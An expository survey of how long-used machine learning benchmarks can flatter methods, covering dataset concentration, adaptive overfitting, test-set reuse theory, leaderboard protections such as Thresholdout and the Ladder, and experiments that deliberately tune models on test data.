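# Comparing machine learning methods on new and on long-used benchmark datasets

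## What a benchmark comparison measures, and how a long-used dataset can distort it

In machine learning, programs learn a skill from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Researchers compare their methods mainly on benchmarks, which are datasets with a fixed task and scoring method that many groups use so that their results are comparable. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) traces the practice to the late 1980s, when DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, needed to judge whether the artificial intelligence projects it funded were making progress. The agency had developers work on concrete problems with public data, then scored their programs on data the developers had not seen.

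Many benchmarks no longer meet that last condition. Their test data are on the internet, and researchers have tested and refined methods on the same examples for a decade or more. A method refined for that long on one dataset may score well partly because it has been fitted to that dataset, and a newer method with a lower score may do better on other datasets. Researchers can check this by comparing the methods on data that nobody could have tuned for, though what they learn depends on what is new about the data and how each method achieved its score on the old dataset.

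### Training, validation and test sets

CIFAR-10 is a typical benchmark. According to Krizhevsky's page *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, it holds 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as frogs, trucks and ships. A training procedure uses the 50,000 photographs in the training set to adjust a model's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels.

Training leaves some choices open, such as how many layers a neural network should have or how long to train it. To settle them, a researcher usually holds back part of the training data, say 5,000 photographs, as a validation set, tries several settings and keeps the one that scores best there. The remaining 10,000 photographs are the test set, meant only for the final score. If neither the training nor the choice of settings has touched them, the share that the model gets right is a fair estimate of how it would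 do on more photographs of the same kind. (The names are not always reliable. ImageNet is a much larger benchmark with 1,000 classes, and most papers on it use its official "validation set" as the test set, as Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) note in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*)

A model trained on CIFAR-10 is a particular set of numbers that can only sort pictures into the dataset's ten classes. The method is the architecture, training procedure and settings used to produce that model, and a researcher can apply the same method to X-rays or road signs. A benchmark score measures the trained model, but researchers usually report it to support a claim about the method. In *Are We Learning Yet?*, a review of 107 critical surveys from across machine learning, Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021) describe the steps that lead to such a claim: an idea becomes a trained model,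 the model gets a test score, the score beats earlier ones, and readers presume that the idea will help on other problems too.

Researchers can therefore compare methods on new data in two ways. They can use a fresh test set, which consists of new examples for an existing benchmark's task, to score models that are already trained. Or they can train every method again from the start on a novel dataset, which is a different dataset with its own training data. A novel dataset is a withheld dataset if the organisers keep it from the developers until the methods are fixed.

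Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions under which a test score is a sound estimate of performance on the wider population of similar examples. The test data must be independent of the model, they must be a random sample from that population, and there must be enough of them. Test sets are usually large enough. At 95% accuracy on 10,000 photographs, chance moves the score by roughly 0.4 percentage points either way. Independence is harder to ensure. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt observes that test sets should be locked away according to statistical theory, whereas practitioners put them online for anyone to use. Hardt cites a count of more than 15,000 papers with CIFAR-10 results, and the work for each paper included many unpublished evaluations.

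### How few datasets carry the field

*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) is the fullest measurement of dataset use. It sorts 26,691 papers from Papers With Code, a community-run catalogue of results, into 133 tasks, such as image generation and sentiment analysis, and computes a Gini coefficient for each task. This statistic, which economists use to measure income inequality, is 0 if a task's papers use all its datasets equally often and 1 if they all use a single one. By 2020 the median task had a coefficient of 0.60, close to the figure for income in South Africa, the most unequal country in the World Bank's table. With the size and age of the tasks held constant, the coefficient rose by about 0.11 between 2015 and 2020.

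Researchers also often use datasets built for other tasks. In more than half of the computer vision tasks, such datasets accounted for at least 71.9% of dataset use. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, CIFAR-10's makers developed it in 2009 to evaluate generative models, which produce images. It later became a standard test of image recognition. Datasets introduced by just twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses. Language tasks had more datasets of their own and a weaker trend towards concentration, though the size and even the direction of that trend varied with the statistical model.

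Later counts found a similar concentration on a few datasets. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, found that the most popular 5% of vision datasets and 10% of language datasets were used in as many papers as all the others combined. A 2026 survey by Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues, *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, found the same pattern in recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. The 517 papers it covered used 270 datasets, of which 46.1% appeared in only one paper, while the MovieLens collection of film ratings appeared in almost every branch of the subject. In neuromorphic computing, which imitates the nervous system in hardware, *LAND* (2026) reports a median of about one dataset cited per paper.

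The most popular benchmarks change over time. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval*, tracked more than 100,000 conference papers from 2020 to 2025. Use of ImageNet peaked in 2022, and from 2023 many researchers turned to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, and to the mathematics datasets GSM8K and MATH. This looks more like a move to new favourites than a spread across many datasets, and the new favourites are ageing too. MMLU dates from 2020, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic were still reporting MMLU scores in February 2026, according to a list of model releases in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026).

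Researchers have good reasons to share a few datasets. Koch and colleagues point out that a field needs some agreement on what counts as progress, and that large datasets are expensive to build. Sharing also means that a distortion in one popular dataset affects many comparisons, although concentration on a few datasets is not itself evidence that any score is wrong.

### Five ways a long-used dataset can flatter a method

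The best-known worry is adaptive overfitting. A group tries a change to its method, keeps it if the test score goes up, and repeats. Some changes help on any photograph of the same kind, while others happen to suit a few of the 10,000 test photographs, and both raise the test score. This can happen without cheating, even if each group looks at the test set only once, because the next group starts from whichever published method scored highest. A fresh test set of the same kind is the right way to measure this effect, because its examples don't share the accidents of the old ones. A novel dataset also removes the advantage, but it differs in so many other ways that nobody could say how much of a difference in scores came from adaptive overfitting.

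Designing a method around one dataset is less clearly a mistake. Developers working on CIFAR-10 might choose small filters and shallow networks because the pictures are 32 pixels wide, or train on mirror images because flipping a photograph of a frog doesn't change its label. These choices also suit new CIFAR-10 photographs, so they help on a fresh test set just as they did on the old one. But the filters and networks may be wrong for larger pictures, and mirroring is harmful if the task is to read handwriting. Only a different dataset can show that the method's success was limited to data like CIFAR-10.

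Labels can also distort a comparison. ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, but Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate by Shankar and colleagues that about 20% of the images have several plausible ones. If annotators mostly chose "desk" for photographs of a desk with a computer on it, a model can gain points by learning their habit. Freiesleben and Zezulka also report that the differences between models shrank when Beyer and colleagues rescored them against expert labels, with several allowed per image. Random mistakes are less of a danger than habits regular enough for a model to learn. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes theoretical work proving that noisy labels need not spoil a comparison of models.

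Whether new data expose such a habit depends on who labels them and how. A new test set labelled under the old instructions reproduces the habit, as does an entirely new dataset whose makers followed the same convention. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes an extreme case, the BUPA liver dataset. Its last column was a marker for dividing the rows into training and test data. In many highly cited papers, researchers mistook it for the diagnosis and compared methods on how well they predicted it. Somebody had to read what the column meant to find the error, because more patients with the same column would not have revealed it.

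Over the years, a research community learns which learning rates, training schedules and image distortions work well with a popular dataset, and each new method starts from those settings. Longjohn and colleagues call this over-adaptation at a macro level. For example, Liao and colleagues recount that in 2018 a collection of small training refinements raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, an established architecture, by four percentage points on ImageNet, which put it ahead of newer architectures that had supposedly surpassed it. A method that resembles its predecessors can reuse such refinements, while researchers have to find new ones for an unfamiliar method. Testing the same models on a fresh test set doesn't remove this advantage. A novel dataset removes it only if researchers retune every method on it with the same tuning budget, measured in settings tried or computing time.

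Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in the training data. In CIFAR-100, the 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10, 10% of the test images have duplicates in the training set, and Liao and colleagues report that accuracy fell by up to 14% in relative terms once the duplicates were removed. For language models, which train on huge collections of web text, the risk grows as a benchmark ages, because people copy its questions from site to site. Testing a model on questions written after its training ended exposes the problem. A novel dataset does so only if it was not online before then. An obscure dataset from 2015 is novel to an image classifier trained from scratch, but a language model may well have been trained on it.

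### Two biases that pull in opposite directions

Old datasets favour established methods in one respect, because other people have spent years tuning those methods on them, compared with months for a new method. But the new method's inventors usually publish the comparison. They choose which datasets to report and tend to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. Liao and colleagues found this uneven tuning in several subfields.

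The two biases are hard to separate, as an example shows. Suppose the new method is truly better by 0.5 points, the old one has gained 1 point from accumulated tuning on this dataset, and the inventors' extra care adds 1.5 points to their own method's score. The published lead is 0.5 − 1 + 1.5 = 1 point. If the inventors repeat the comparison on a new dataset of their choosing, the old method loses its 1-point gain but the new one still benefits from their extra care. The lead grows to 2 points, which looks like proof that the old benchmark had held the new method back. A separate team that gave both methods the same tuning budget on the new dataset would find a lead of 0.5 points. (All this assumes that the true difference is the same on both datasets, which it need not be.) Using new data therefore removes only the first bias. To remove the second as well, people with no stake in either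 method have to run the comparison.

### Taking a drop in score apart

When a trained model scores lower on a fresh test set than on the old one, it is tempting to put the whole drop down to overfitting. Recht and colleagues split it into three parts. Write *S* for the old test set and *D* for the population from which it is a sample, *S′* and *D′* for the new test set and its population, and *A* for the model's accuracy on each. Then

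*A*(*S*) − *A*(*S′*) = [*A*(*S*) − *A*(*D*)] + [*A*(*D*) − *A*(*D′*)] + [*A*(*D′*) − *A*(*S′*)]

The equation always holds, because the middle terms cancel. Recht and colleagues write it for error rates, which reverses the signs. The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, the amount by which performance on the old test set exceeds performance on the population it was drawn from. The second is the distribution gap, which arises because the new examples differ in kind or difficulty. The third is sampling error, which arises from chance in which examples were drawn for the new test set.

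An invented example puts numbers to it:

| | Accuracy | Observable? |
|---|---|---|
| Old test set | 95% | yes |
| Old population | 94% | no |
| New population | 90.5% | no |
| New test set | 90% | yes |

The 5-point drop consists of an adaptivity gap of 1 point, a distribution gap of 3.5 points and a sampling error of 0.5 points. But anyone who runs the experiment sees only the 95% and the 90%, which don't show how much of the reported progress was real. The same two figures would result if the model's accuracy on the old population were 91%, with 4 of the 5 points due to adaptive overfitting, or 95%, with no overfitting and harder new photographs.

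Sampling error is the only one of the three parts that statistics can bound in advance. For 10,000 new examples, Recht and colleagues put the 95% confidence interval at no more than one point either way, so sampling error alone cannot explain a drop of 5 points. They saw no clear way to separate the other two parts for a single model, so when they rebuilt the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they scored many models of different ages and looked for a pattern across them.

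### Scores and rankings

A benchmark can overestimate every model's performance on new data and still rank the models correctly. Suppose method A falls from 95% on the old benchmark to 90% on new data, and method B falls from 94% to 89%. Both old scores were too high, but A is still the better choice. If B had fallen only to 90.5%, choosing A based on the old benchmark would have been a mistake. A distribution gap that lowers every score by the same amount does not change the ranking. The ranking changes only when some models lose more than others, which is what one would expect if some models' scores depended more on the old dataset.

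Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude from the work on ImageNet that its scores are a poor guide to accuracy on other image collections, but that its rankings mostly hold there. Hardt goes further and calls rankings, not scores, the main scientific product of benchmarks. On a novel dataset, the ranking is most of what can be compared with earlier results, because every method has been retrained and the task is different. A fall in accuracy from 95% on ten kinds of object to 80% on two hundred kinds of bird does not show whether there was overfitting.

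Rankings also have weaknesses. They ignore the size of a lead, so a method whose lead shrinks from 3 points to 0.1 keeps its place. A high correlation between two long rankings can also hide changes at the top. If thirty models score from 60% to 95%, almost any sensible dataset will rank the weak ones below the strong ones, and the correlation will be high even if the top three have changed places. Researchers are usually choosing between those top three, whose scores may be so close that their order depends on which test examples happened to be sampled.

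## What theory says about testing many methods on one dataset

Chance decides which examples are in a test set, so every model's score is a little too high or too low. When researchers score many models on the same test set, the highest score is probably too high by chance. Theory limits the size of this error, and the limit is small if the researchers fixed all the methods in advance but much larger if they designed later methods using earlier scores.

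### Methods fixed in advance

Suppose researchers have *k* models, all chosen without looking at the test set, and *n* test examples. For a single model, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, says that the test accuracy differs from the true accuracy by more than ε with a probability of at most 2·exp(−2ε²*n*). The probability that this happens to at least one of the *k* models is at most *k* times as large, a step known as the union bound. Setting the total equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for ε gives

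2*k*·exp(−2ε²*n*) = δ, so ε = √( ln(2*k*/δ) / (2*n*) )

With 1,000 models, 10,000 test examples and δ = 0.05, ε is about 2.3 points, so there is a 95% chance that all 1,000 scores are within 2.3 points of their true values. For one model ε is 1.4 points, and for a million it is 3.0, because ε depends on the number of models only through its logarithm.

"True accuracy" here means accuracy on the population that the test set came from. The theory of test set reuse covers only the adaptivity gap, which is the difference between a test score and true accuracy. It applies to new examples from the same population and does not limit how accuracy can change on a novel dataset. Dataset-specific choices, such as small filters for CIFAR-10, raise true accuracy, so they are real progress under this theory.

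### The step that fails

Hoeffding's inequality requires the model to be chosen independently of the test examples. A researcher who looks at ten scores and builds the eleventh model from the best three has used the test set to choose that model. The union bound still holds, but Hoeffding's inequality no longer gives a valid probability for each model to put into it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, describe this problem for data analysis in general. Steps that are each reliable for any input fixed beforehand can mislead when combined if the input to a later step came from the same data.

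One way to repair the proof is to list every model that the researcher might have built. A score on *n* examples can take *n* + 1 values, from none right to all right. If the scores so far determine the next model, there are *n* + 1 possible second models, (*n* + 1)² possible third models, and so on. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, show that the list for *k* rounds has at most (*n* + 1)^(*k*−1) models. The list is fixed before anyone sees a score, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to every model on it. But with 1,000 rounds and 10,000 examples, the natural logarithm of this limit is about 9,200, which makes ε about 68 points, too large to be useful.

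### The majority-vote attack

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack which shows that the danger is real and that the weak guarantee is not just the result of a clumsy proof. Suppose a test set has 10,000 hidden labels, split equally between two classes, and an attacker sees only the scores. The attacker submits 1,000 classifiers that each label every example by coin toss. Each classifier gets about 5,000 examples right, with a standard deviation of 50, so the scores vary around 50% by about half a percentage point.

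The attacker keeps every guesser that scored above 50% and reverses all the answers of those that scored below 50%, so a score of 49.6% becomes 50.4%. (Blum and Hardt discard the low scorers, which leaves about half as many voters.) The guessers now average 50.4%, and the attacker takes a majority vote of their answers on each example.

On any one test example, about 504 of the 1,000 votes are right on average, with a standard deviation of about 16. The majority is wrong only if 500 or fewer votes are right, which is a quarter of a standard deviation below the average. Under a normal distribution, this happens about 40% of the time, so the majority vote scores about 60% on the test set. On new examples, the votes are still coin tosses, so the true accuracy of the majority vote is 50%.

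The same calculation works for any *k* and *n*. After the reversals, a guesser's average advantage over 50% is 1/√(2π*n*). With *k* voters the expected surplus of right votes is *k*/√(2π*n*), while chance moves the count by only √*k*/2. The ratio of the two is √(2*k*/(π*n*)), and as long as it is small, the vote gains about

(1/π)·√(*k*/*n*)

The gain grows with √*k* because the surplus grows in proportion to *k*, while the chance variation grows only with √*k*. A larger test set reduces the gain because luck affects each guesser's score less. The gain doubles with four times as many guessers and halves with four times as many test examples.

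The best single guesser out of 1,000 would score about 51.6%, which is within the 2.3-point gain that the bound for fixed methods allows. The vote, which is the only submission that depends on earlier scores, gains 10 points. Rounding the reported scores does little to prevent this. Blum and Hardt proved that the gain still grows with √(*k*/*n*) if every reported score is off by up to 1/√*n*, which is one point here. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning contests, was rounding much more finely, to five decimal places.

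Although nobody builds an image classifier from random guesses, Mania and colleagues point out that the attack resembles the common practice of combining the best-performing models into an ensemble.

### Adding noise to the answers

The first remedy is to add random noise to the reported scores. The noise has to be large enough that replacing any single test example would barely change the probability of any score. This property, called differential privacy, comes from research on protecting personal data. It carries over to anything a researcher computes from the scores, including the next model. A model that would have come out almost the same with any one example replaced cannot be closely fitted to the test set. Mania and colleagues note that, in the worst case, noisy scores allow quadratically more queries than exact scores do. To keep the error fixed for *k* queries, the test set then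 has to grow with √*k* instead of *k*.

Dwork and colleagues save on noise by answering only when there is something to report. Their procedure, Thresholdout, holds both the training set and the test set, and handles each model in four steps:

1. It computes the model's accuracy on the training set and on the test set.
2. It compares the difference with a threshold, such as one point, to which it has added noise.
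3. If the difference is below the threshold, it returns the training accuracy. The researcher learns only that the two figures roughly agree.
4. If the difference is above the threshold, it returns the test accuracy with noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Thresholdout would mostly respond to the majority-vote attack with the guessers' training accuracies, which contain no information about the test labels. Dwork and colleagues proved that the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the test set, as long as the number of answers that count against the budget grows more slowly than the square of that size.

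The procedure would be harder to use on a benchmark. Large neural networks get almost every training example right, so their training accuracy is far from their test accuracy and nearly every question would use up some of the budget. The proof does allow other estimates in place of the training accuracy, such as accuracy on a separate validation set. The theorem also requires about 7 million test examples for 1,000 questions, an error of at most 5 points, δ = 0.05 and a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues chose simple constants over tight ones, so the real requirement may be much lower.

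### Reporting only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt made the problem easier by requiring an accurate score only for the best submission so far, which is all a contest leaderboard needs. Their procedure, the Ladder, compares each new submission's error rate with the lowest it has reported. If the new rate is lower by more than a fixed step, say 5 points, the Ladder reports it, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it repeats the previous lowest rate, and the researcher learns only that there was no clear improvement.

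The proof again counts the models that a researcher might have built, but there are far fewer this time, because an error rate can fall by 5 points at most about twenty times before it reaches zero. Everything the researcher has seen can be reconstructed from which submissions set a record and what each record was. For 1,000 submissions, this information takes about 360 bits, so there are at most 2³⁶⁰ possible models, compared with roughly 10,000⁹⁹⁹ if the researcher sees exact scores.

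With 10,000 test examples and δ = 0.05, the argument guarantees that the reported record is within about 16 points of the truth, 5 of which come from the step. This margin is wider than the 10 points that the majority vote gains from 1,000 exact scores. The Ladder's advantage is that the margin hardly grows with more submissions. It is 19 points for a million submissions, whereas a million exact scores would let an attacker work out all 10,000 labels. With the best choice of step, the error scales roughly as the cube root of log(*kn*)/*n*. Blum and Hardt also proved that no procedure can do better than the square root of log(*k*)/*n*, even for methods fixed in advance.

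In practice the Ladder does much better than its guarantee. Random guesses rarely set records, because each record makes the next one harder to reach, so a majority vote has only a few record-setting guesses to combine. Blum and Hardt tested a version that sets its own step size from the variation in the data, using 4,000 labels. The majority vote gained little against this version but got a strongly inflated score under ordinary Kaggle scoring. They also reran a real Kaggle contest on photo quality, with 1,785 usable submissions, and the ranking barely changed. The contest had shown little overfitting to begin with, so the rerun shows that the Ladder does no harm to honest entrants, but not that it prevents overfitting.

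The Ladder may also explain why reused benchmarks might stay reliable without any protection. If researchers ignore small differences and build only on results that clearly beat the previous best, they are in effect following the Ladder's rule.

### Benchmarks with more than one ranking

This explanation assumes one record to beat. Many benchmarks for language models report a score for each of several tasks, and users weight the tasks differently. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) studied the Ladder's guarantee in that case.

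Their example, written here as error rates, shows the difficulty. Model A has an error rate of 10% on the first task and 90% on the second, model B has 40% on both, and model C has 90% and 10%. If the benchmark reports only the average, A sets a record at 50%, B improves it to 40%, and C's 50% reveals nothing about the test set. But a user who cares only about the second task would rank C first. To serve users with any weighting of the tasks, a benchmark has to report all three models, and each report reveals some information about the test set.

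The number of models that can take the lead one after another can grow exponentially with the number of tasks, even if each must lead by a clear margin under some weighting. Allouah and Duchi proved that the necessary test set grows accordingly. At a fixed accuracy and a fixed number of tasks, its size grows only with log *k*, as it does for the ordinary Ladder. Once the number of tasks reaches a sufficiently large multiple of log *k*, the test set has to grow with √*k*, and reporting only the best models no longer helps, even if the benchmark publishes no scores and only names an approximate winner for each weighting.

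They also propose a remedy, the Frontier Ladder. It keeps a new model's scores only if they clearly beat all the retained ones under at least one weighting, and it adds noise to both the comparison and the retained scores. The test set it needs is close to the smallest possible, but must still grow with the number of tasks.

To test whether the problem arises on real benchmarks, Allouah and Duchi attacked four of them using stored answers. They picked two language models with complementary strengths and created thousands of random routers, which assign each question to one of the two models by coin toss. They submitted the routers and combined the promising ones by majority vote. In one condition, they saw a router's score on each task unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on every task and better on at least one. In the other, they saw a router's overall score only if it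 set a new record. A "false winner" is a final router that beats all the genuine models on the reused questions but not on held-out ones.

| Benchmark | Reused questions | Submissions | False winners, task scores shown | False winners, overall records only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 1,064 | 32,768 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 204 | 2,048 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 2,721 | 32,768 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
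| Open LLM Leaderboard | 1,278 | 32,768 | 100% | 61.2% |

Each percentage is the share of 250 trials. The final router never came first on the held-out questions. On HELM Lite, the attacker saw the scores of almost 13,000 routers in the first condition and almost none in the second, which explains the contrast. Hiding all but clear improvements only partly solved the problem. When Allouah and Duchi required a margin of half a point on HELM Capabilities, false winners fell to 66.8% with task scores and 8.4% with overall records.

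The results for overall records are also concerning. On three of the four benchmarks, the attack succeeded more than half the time against feedback that resembled the Ladder's but had no minimum step. However, the test sets are small, and the attacker made 10 to 31 submissions per reused question. Ordinary developers don't submit random routers, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in normal work.

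### Why practice may be milder than the worst case

Researchers who tested old models on new examples for CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Kaggle contests found little of the overfitting that the majority vote can cause. Three further explanations for this each depend on a quantity that we can at least estimate.

Two models agree on an example when both are right or both are wrong. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models and found that pairs agreed on 85% of the images on average, whereas they would have agreed on 62% if the models made their mistakes independently. The union bound adds up the models' chances of a misleading score as if no two models could have misleading scores on the same test set. When models are alike, a test set that overstates one model's accuracy also overstates the others', so the chance that at least one score is misleading is smaller than the bound.

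When methods are fixed in advance, their similarity narrows the margin of error only slightly. Using exact probabilities instead of Hoeffding's inequality, Mania and colleagues calculated that 257,397 models of typical accuracy could be tested on ImageNet's 50,000 test images with 95% confidence that every score is within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. Accounting for similarity raises that number about fourfold, but the margin of error depends on the number of models only through its logarithm. The number of models rises to about 100 million under the assumption that all models get a set of easy images right and err independently on the rest, which Mania and colleagues acknowledge is not exactly true.

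For methods that depend on earlier scores, their theorem requires every model that the researchers might have built to resemble one of a fairly small set of models. They did not measure how large that set is for a real research community. They also do not explain why the models are so similar, or whether models are as similar outside image classification.

The second quantity is the number of classes, *m*. On 50,000 examples, a random guesser's score varies by about 0.22 points with two classes but only 0.014 points with 1,000, so an attacker has less chance variation to exploit. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, proved that the gain is at most of the order of √(*k*/(*nm*)), ignoring logarithms, so the same gain takes about *m* times as many queries. This limit holds only up to roughly *n*/*m* queries,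 which is 50 for ImageNet. Beyond that, the limit is of the order of *k*/*n*, although the known attack that reaches it is not computationally efficient.

A real attacker also starts with a good model, which rules out most of the classes for each image. Feldman and colleagues' most effective attack on ImageNet considered only a model's top two answers for each image and gained about 3 points with 5,000 queries. The majority vote would gain about 10 points on a two-class test set of the same size. Having many classes therefore makes overfitting harder, but this protection weakens as models narrow down the plausible answers.

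The third quantity is the length of a method's description. If *b* bits are enough to describe a method, it is one of at most 2^*b* methods, and the union bound limits the error to the order of √(*b*/*n*), however many other methods researchers tried. The millions of numbers inside a trained network don't count toward this length, because anyone can produce an equivalent network by following the training recipe from a new random start.

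The length of a method's description depends on what the reader already knows. Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, imagine an expert who fell asleep when the test set was created and has just woken up. The expert knows everything discovered before falling asleep, so the instruction "train with momentum 0.9" is enough. Batch normalization was invented later and may have become popular because it raised scores on this test set, so the description has to spell it out, which takes about 100 bits.

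Arora and Zhang estimated that it takes between 426 and 1,032 bits to describe ResNet-152, an ImageNet network, to an expert. The figure depends on which of two methods is used to count the bits in English text, and on whether the expert already knows how AlexNet, a network from 2012, was made. ResNet-152's error rate on the test set was 4.49%, counting an answer as wrong if the right label was not among the network's top five. Under the bound, its true error rate is at most 7.39% to 9.49%, depending on the length of the description.

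This explanation is the strongest of the three because it gives a usable bound for any amount of adaptive testing, but the bound is too coarse to confirm a ranking. DenseNet-264, another network that Arora and Zhang examined, scored 0.8 points worse than ResNet-152, a difference much smaller than the bound's margin of 3 to 5 points. The theory also doesn't explain why successful methods should have short descriptions. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested whether they do, using AI research agents, in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*.

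A short description also doesn't show that a method will work on other kinds of data. The recipe for ResNet-152 includes training on mirror images, which takes only a few words to describe but suits photographs and not handwriting.

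## Experiments that tune methods on the test set on purpose

For a real benchmark, nobody knows what scores researchers would have reached without seeing the test results. Experimenters can find out on a small scale by training one pool of models and choosing the best model twice, once by validation scores and once by test scores.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) deliberately tuned hyperparameters on the test set in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that researchers choose before training starts. Textbooks forbid choosing them on the test set, but researchers often do so when the official test labels are secret. For example, the developers of the language model RoBERTa kept the version that scored best on the public validation set of GLUE, a collection of language tasks, and reported its score on that same set.

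### One pool of models, two winners

The experiment covers five benchmarks, with eight architectures on each. For every architecture, Fregonara and colleagues went through the following steps 30 times:

1. They drew a new training set from the benchmark's examples and divided the unused examples at random into a validation set and a test set of equal size.
2. They drew 30 random combinations of hyperparameters, including the random seed that determines the network's starting numbers.
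3. They trained a model with each combination and recorded its accuracy on both sets.
4. They picked the model with the highest validation accuracy and the model with the highest test accuracy.

This took 7,200 trained models per benchmark and 36,000 in all. The measure of overfitting is

Δ = (test accuracy of the test-tuned choice) − (test accuracy of the validation-tuned choice)

Δ cannot be negative, because the test-tuned choice has the highest test accuracy in the pool. It is zero if the same model scores highest on both sets, which happened in almost half of the CIFAR-10 runs. Since the validation and test sets are random halves of the same leftover examples, the two choices are, on average, equally good on new data. The average Δ therefore estimates the adaptivity gap from 30 tries.

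The table gives averages over the eight architectures, in percentage points. The last column is the standard deviation of the validation-tuned model's test accuracy across the 30 runs.

| Benchmark | Task | Test examples | Average Δ | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | recognise digits turned into short signals | 736 | 1.13 | 2.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | recognise objects in photographs | 11,040 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
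| RTE (GLUE) | judge whether one text follows from another | 509 | 1.80 | 2.26 |
| MRPC (GLUE) | recognise paraphrases | 750 | 1.28 | 1.34 |
| CoLA (GLUE) | recognise grammatical sentences | 1,763 | 0.62 | 0.88 |

All 40 combinations of architecture and benchmark showed some overfitting. It was smallest on CIFAR-10, which had by far the most test examples, and largest on RTE, which had the fewest. Researchers can exploit a test set only a little by tuning hyperparameters. When Fregonara and colleagues trained models directly on the test examples, accuracy rose to between 98.9% and 100%. Tuning hyperparameters on the test set achieved at most 9.6% of that possible gain.

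Fregonara and colleagues confirmed that the gain was not real by scoring the chosen CIFAR-10 models on CIFAR-10.1, a separate test set of 2,000 photographs that Recht and colleagues had put together to replicate the original one. The validation-tuned models averaged 86.16% and the test-tuned ones 86.12%. Both groups had scored about 94% on the original test set, so test tuning can explain only about a tenth of a point of the nearly 8-point drop.

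In 35 of the 40 cases, the average Δ was smaller than the variation between runs, and Fregonara and colleagues conclude that the overfitting is no worse than ordinary experimental noise. This comparison is lenient because most of the variation comes from which examples land in the test set. On RTE, for instance, sampling 509 examples alone produces a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, out of a total of 2.26. On a public benchmark, everyone uses the same test examples, so an easy test set helps all the methods, while test tuning helps only those who do it.

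### Tuning every method on the test set, or only one

When Fregonara and colleagues tuned all eight architectures on the test set, the average ranking hardly changed. It was identical to the validation-tuned ranking on MNIST-1D, CIFAR-10 and RTE. On MRPC and CoLA, one pair of adjacent architectures swapped places, each pair at most 0.3 points apart. The top architecture stayed the same on all five benchmarks.

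By contrast, when one architecture was tuned on the test set and its rivals on the validation set, 18 of the 40 architectures moved up at least one place. On three of the five benchmarks, an architecture that was not the best could take first place.

The two leaders on RTE show why:

| | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both validation-tuned | 73.62% | 73.08% | RoBERTa by 0.54 points |
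| Only DeBERTa test-tuned | 73.62% | 74.65% | DeBERTa by 1.03 points |
| Both test-tuned | 74.88% | 74.65% | RoBERTa by 0.23 points |

Test tuning raised both scores by similar amounts, so most of the gain cancels when both methods are tuned this way. If only DeBERTa is tuned on the test set, its lead grows by the full 1.57 points. A researcher who tunes without the test set therefore cannot fairly compare the result with a published score from a test-tuned rival. If the rival's paper reports the test tuning, the researcher can tune both methods that way and at least get a usable ranking.

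On CIFAR-10, only one architecture moved up even in the unfair comparison, because the gaps between most architectures were larger than the 0.1 or 0.2 points that test tuning added. As Fregonara and colleagues point out, the stable ranking there is weak evidence about whether test tuning is harmless. The evidence for stable rankings comes from the other four benchmarks.

The gains from tuning on the test set cancelled out partly because every architecture had the same budget of 30 tries. On a long-used benchmark, an established method may have had thousands of tries and a new one a few dozen. Comparing them falls somewhere between the fair case and the unfair one. The experiment did not test unequal budgets.

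### Climbing a public leaderboard

Koleiev, Stratiichuk and colleagues (2026), in *An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting*, deliberately tuned on the test data of leaderboards that drug researchers use. The Therapeutics Data Commons, an open collection of datasets, has 22 leaderboards for ADMET properties, which describe how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes a drug and whether the drug is toxic. Anyone can download the test molecules with their labels.

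The team, partly from the company Receptor.AI, used its own prediction method. In the honest version, a program first chose which descriptions of a molecule to use and then tuned the hyperparameters, judging each choice on repeated splits of the training data. In the overfitted version, it judged both kinds of choice on the test data instead. Both steps build on earlier scores, so this search was adaptive, unlike drawing 30 random settings.

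The version not tuned on the test set reached the top three on 2 of the 22 leaderboards. The overfitted version did so on 10 and ranked first on five of them. Overfitting improved the method's best rank on 15 leaderboards, left it unchanged on six and lowered it on one. For clearance by liver microsomes, a measure of how fast the liver breaks down a drug, the method rose from 14th to first. For drug-induced liver injury, it rose from 16th to second, and its score increased from 0.86 to 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

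Koleiev and colleagues also found two public entries whose developer had apparently tuned them on test data by accident. A wrong function call had mixed test molecules into the data used to choose hyperparameters. After correction, one entry fell from first place to third and the other from second to eighth.

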